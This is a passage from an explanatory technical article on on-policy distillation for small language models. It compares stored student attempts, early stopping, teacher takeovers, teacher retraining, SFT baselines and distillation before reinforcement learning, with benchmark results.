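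The student's own text still mattered. Storing the teacher's solutions instead gave worse results, and an initial round of SFT on those solutions also lowered the final scores. But stored attempts only work well if the student's first attempts are good enough to learn from. When the student was a base model, stored attempts did worse than fresh ones. A student that starts out writing badly needs to replace its early attempts as it improves. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found limits to stored attempts in search tasks, where the documents in the text depend on the student's queries.

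### Cutting attempts short

If the late part of an attempt gets the least reliable scores, the simplest remedy is to stop early, which also saves computation. Liang and colleagues' method, ADWIN, chooses the stopping point during training. It continues a few attempts to their full length in the background and compares the update from the full attempts with the updates from only their first 64, 128 or more tokens, up to 2,048. It then uses the shortest length whose update points in roughly the same direction as the full one.

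With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, ADWIN averaged 40.3% on six mathematics and programming benchmarks. Training on full attempts averaged 37.2%, and ADWIN used about a quarter as much computation. A fixed schedule of gradually longer attempts scored 35.1%, doing better than full attempts in mathematics but worse in programming.

Stopping early can also keep a student from learning the later steps of a solution. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which began at about 12% on a set of mathematics tests. The model reached 30.1% after 250 training steps with full attempts, but with a method that always stops early, it reached about 24% within 50 steps and then stopped improving. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained on only the first quarter of each stored attempt, even though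 they added attempts to keep the number of tokens the same.

A base model probably has more to learn about finishing a solution than a model that already writes complete ones, so early stopping looks best suited to the first part of a base model's training.

### Letting the teacher take over

Xu and colleagues' method, Relay-OPD, has the teacher repair the student's attempt and then lets the student continue. The teacher takes over when its first choice for the next token is a word that signals a change of direction, such as "Wait" or "However", and none of the student's top five choices is such a word. The teacher writes that word and three more paragraphs of about 23 tokens each, then hands back to the student. The attempt ends after the teacher's second turn. Training then uses the ordinary token scores on the whole text, including the teacher's part. Unlike PICO, Relay-OPD needs neither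 an expert solution nor an answer check.

The table gives average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks. The teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored 61.3%.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.8 | 24.8 |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 17.8 | 33.2 |
| GRPO | 24.7 | 34.4 |
| on-policy distillation | 28.0 | 41.2 |
| the same, attempts cut at 4,096 tokens | 30.4 | 45.5 |
| Relay-OPD | 31.0 | 47.0 |

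A fixed limit of 4,096 tokens achieves most of the same improvement over ordinary on-policy distillation. The remaining lead, 1.5 points for the larger student and 0.6 for the smaller, is sensitive to the settings. Allowing four takeovers instead of two lowered the larger student's average to 44.0%, and looking at the student's top ten choices instead of its top five lowered it to 43.1%. The teacher's text does seem to help, since the student scored 46.3% with a single takeover and 43.5% when the attempt ended at the point where the teacher would have taken over.

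These students may also have already had the skill they were being taught. Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer more directly, and the experiments used the direct mode. In that mode, Relay-OPD raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's AIME 2024 score from 12.6% to 42.7%, and Zhao and colleagues' stored attempts raised it to 50.3%. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the same model scores 48.3% in its long-reasoning mode without further training. Much of the gain could therefore come from bringing longer reasoning into the direct mode, which would make the experiments weaker evidence about students that lack the skill altogether.

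### Training the teacher on the student's text

Ma and colleagues improved the teacher instead. In Prep-OPD, the teacher is given the student's unfinished attempts and trained with GRPO to reach the correct answer from there. It can't delete anything, so it has to learn to notice and recover from mistakes. They compared this teacher with the original and with one trained on the same pool of problems, starting each solution from the beginning.

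| Teacher | Solving alone | Continuing the student's text | Student after distillation | Student after distillation with takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 57.8 | 53.7 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| trained on whole problems | 61.6 | 54.2 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| trained on the student's text | 60.2 | 56.7 | 41.3 | 47.7 |

Training the teacher on whole problems made it nearly four points better at solving them but no better at teaching. Training it on the student's text added about two points to the student's score, with or without takeovers. Three runs of the full method averaged 47.4%, compared with 45.2% for takeovers with the teacher trained on whole problems, so the gain is small but probably real. Takeovers added about six points with every teacher, more than the extra training of the teacher did.

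The result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that skill at mathematics differs from skill at teaching. But the teacher that was better at mathematics did almost no harm here, whereas Wang and colleagues' left its student near 2%. One likely reason is that Ma and colleagues' student, unlike Wang and colleagues' base model, had already learned to write complete solutions.

The same teacher also helped Qwen3-0.6B, although it had never trained on that model's text. Qwen3-0.6B scored 30.8%, compared with 29.6% when the teacher trained on whole problems did the takeovers. A developer could therefore prepare one teacher for several students instead of repeating the extra reinforcement learning for each.

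### When copying teaches more

SFT looks like a poor alternative in the experiments so far, but it may not have been run well. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) repeated four published comparisons, choosing a suitable learning rate for each method and training SFT only on correct teacher solutions. On-policy distillation stayed ahead in all four, but its lead shrank, from 34 points to 3 in one comparison and from 6 points to 0.1 in another. Limozin and colleagues had similarly found that faulty baselines made methods that mix imitation with reinforcement learning look better than they were.

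In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train teachers on different skills, then combined the skills in one student. One set of teachers covered mathematics, following instructions and database queries. The other covered three tasks that need many actions in a row, such as shopping on a simulated website. The table shows how much of the teachers' improvement a 1.7-billion-parameter student recovered and, in brackets, how many points it gained or lost on tests of other skills.

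| Teacher size and method | Mixed skills | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, SFT | 94.7% (−6.3) | 98.3% (−5.4) |
| 1.7B, on-policy distillation | 96.9% (−6.1) | 96.8% (−2.1) |
| 8B, SFT | 92.5% (−9.2) | 99.3% (−14.8) |
| 8B, on-policy distillation | 77.4% (−2.3) | 73.3% (−3.3) |

When the teachers were versions of the student itself, the two methods did about equally well. With the larger teachers, SFT recovered much more of the new skills but did far more damage to the old ones. The larger teachers differ more from the student, and SFT forces it to work the way they do. On-policy distillation changes the student less, so it keeps more of what it already knows but learns less of the new skill. The better choice depends on whether the developer wants a specialist or a general assistant.

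The experiment with same-sized teachers also shows that a student can learn from token scores even if it rarely succeeds. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on the first set of skills completed about 5% to 7% of the household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, and it was probably no better before that training. On-policy distillation from teachers that had learned the game and the other two multi-step tasks gave the student 99% of the teachers' improvement. These teachers started as copies of the student, so they were about as compatible with it as a teacher can be.

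SFT also used much less compute. For the 8-billion-parameter student, on-policy distillation took 383 GPU-hours on the mixed skills and 416 on the multi-step tasks, compared with 26 and 18 for SFT. The SFT figures exclude the compute used to generate the teachers' solutions, though a developer only has to generate them once and can reuse them in later runs. Most of the extra time in on-policy distillation went to generating the student's attempts. Training on stored attempts would save much of that time, at least for tasks where the student doesn't have to interact with anything while it writes.

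### Distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning

A student that has learned from a teacher's scores can go on to learn from its own successes. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OPDSearch+*, training a student to answer questions with a search engine. The student, Qwen2.5-3B, was a base model that had not first trained on any teacher's solutions. The teacher, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had no special training for the task. The student searched Wikipedia and wrote its answers, and the teacher scored everything except the retrieved passages. After 150 steps, they removed the teacher and trained the student with GRPO, rewarding correct answers.

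Ye and colleagues used a different formula for the scores, weighting each token by the teacher's probability divided by the student's, up to a maximum of 10. In the arithmetic example, "8" would get a weight of 0.04, "×" 1 and "3" 1.2. No weight is negative, but a token with a small weight still loses probability to tokens with larger ones. Apart from the cap, the average effect is the same as SFT on the teacher's choice of next token, given whatever the student has written so far. They found this version much more stable than the usual kind. Two alternatives based on the usual approach broke down within about 20 steps with the same settings, though settings chosen for them might have prevented this.

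The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. The first column is the average over all seven benchmarks, and the second is the average over only the four whose questions require combining several facts.

| Model or training | All questions | Questions needing several facts |
|---|---|---|
| 14B teacher | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| reinforcement learning alone | 35.2 | 23.1 |
| on-policy distillation alone | 36.6 | 30.8 |
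| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 41.9 | 35.4 |
| on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning | 44.0 | 38.1 |

Distillation alone brought the student close to its teacher, and reinforcement learning then took it further than the teacher. Nearly all of the combination's advantage over reinforcement learning alone came from the harder questions. On simple ones, reinforcement learning alone scored almost as well (51.4% against 52.0%). A student can find one fact by trial and error, but it rarely finds a whole sequence of useful searches that way, so it gets few rewards to learn from. Han and colleagues' four expert examples had helped their search agent with the same problem.

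SFT on the teacher's successful searches, followed by reinforcement learning, gave about three quarters of the total gain. So most of the benefit came from learning from the teacher before reinforcement learning, by either method, and a smaller part came from having the teacher score the student's own text.

The teacher didn't have to outperform a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. A 7-billion-parameter teacher reached only 30.8% itself, yet the student trained first on its token scores reached 42.1% after reinforcement learning. Running the two stages in sequence mattered more. When Ye and colleagues combined the 14-billion-parameter teacher's scores and the answer reward in a single stage, the student reached only 36.6%, the same as with distillation alone. Training on a teacher's scores keeps pushing the student to answer like the teacher, and here the student improved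 most once that training stopped.
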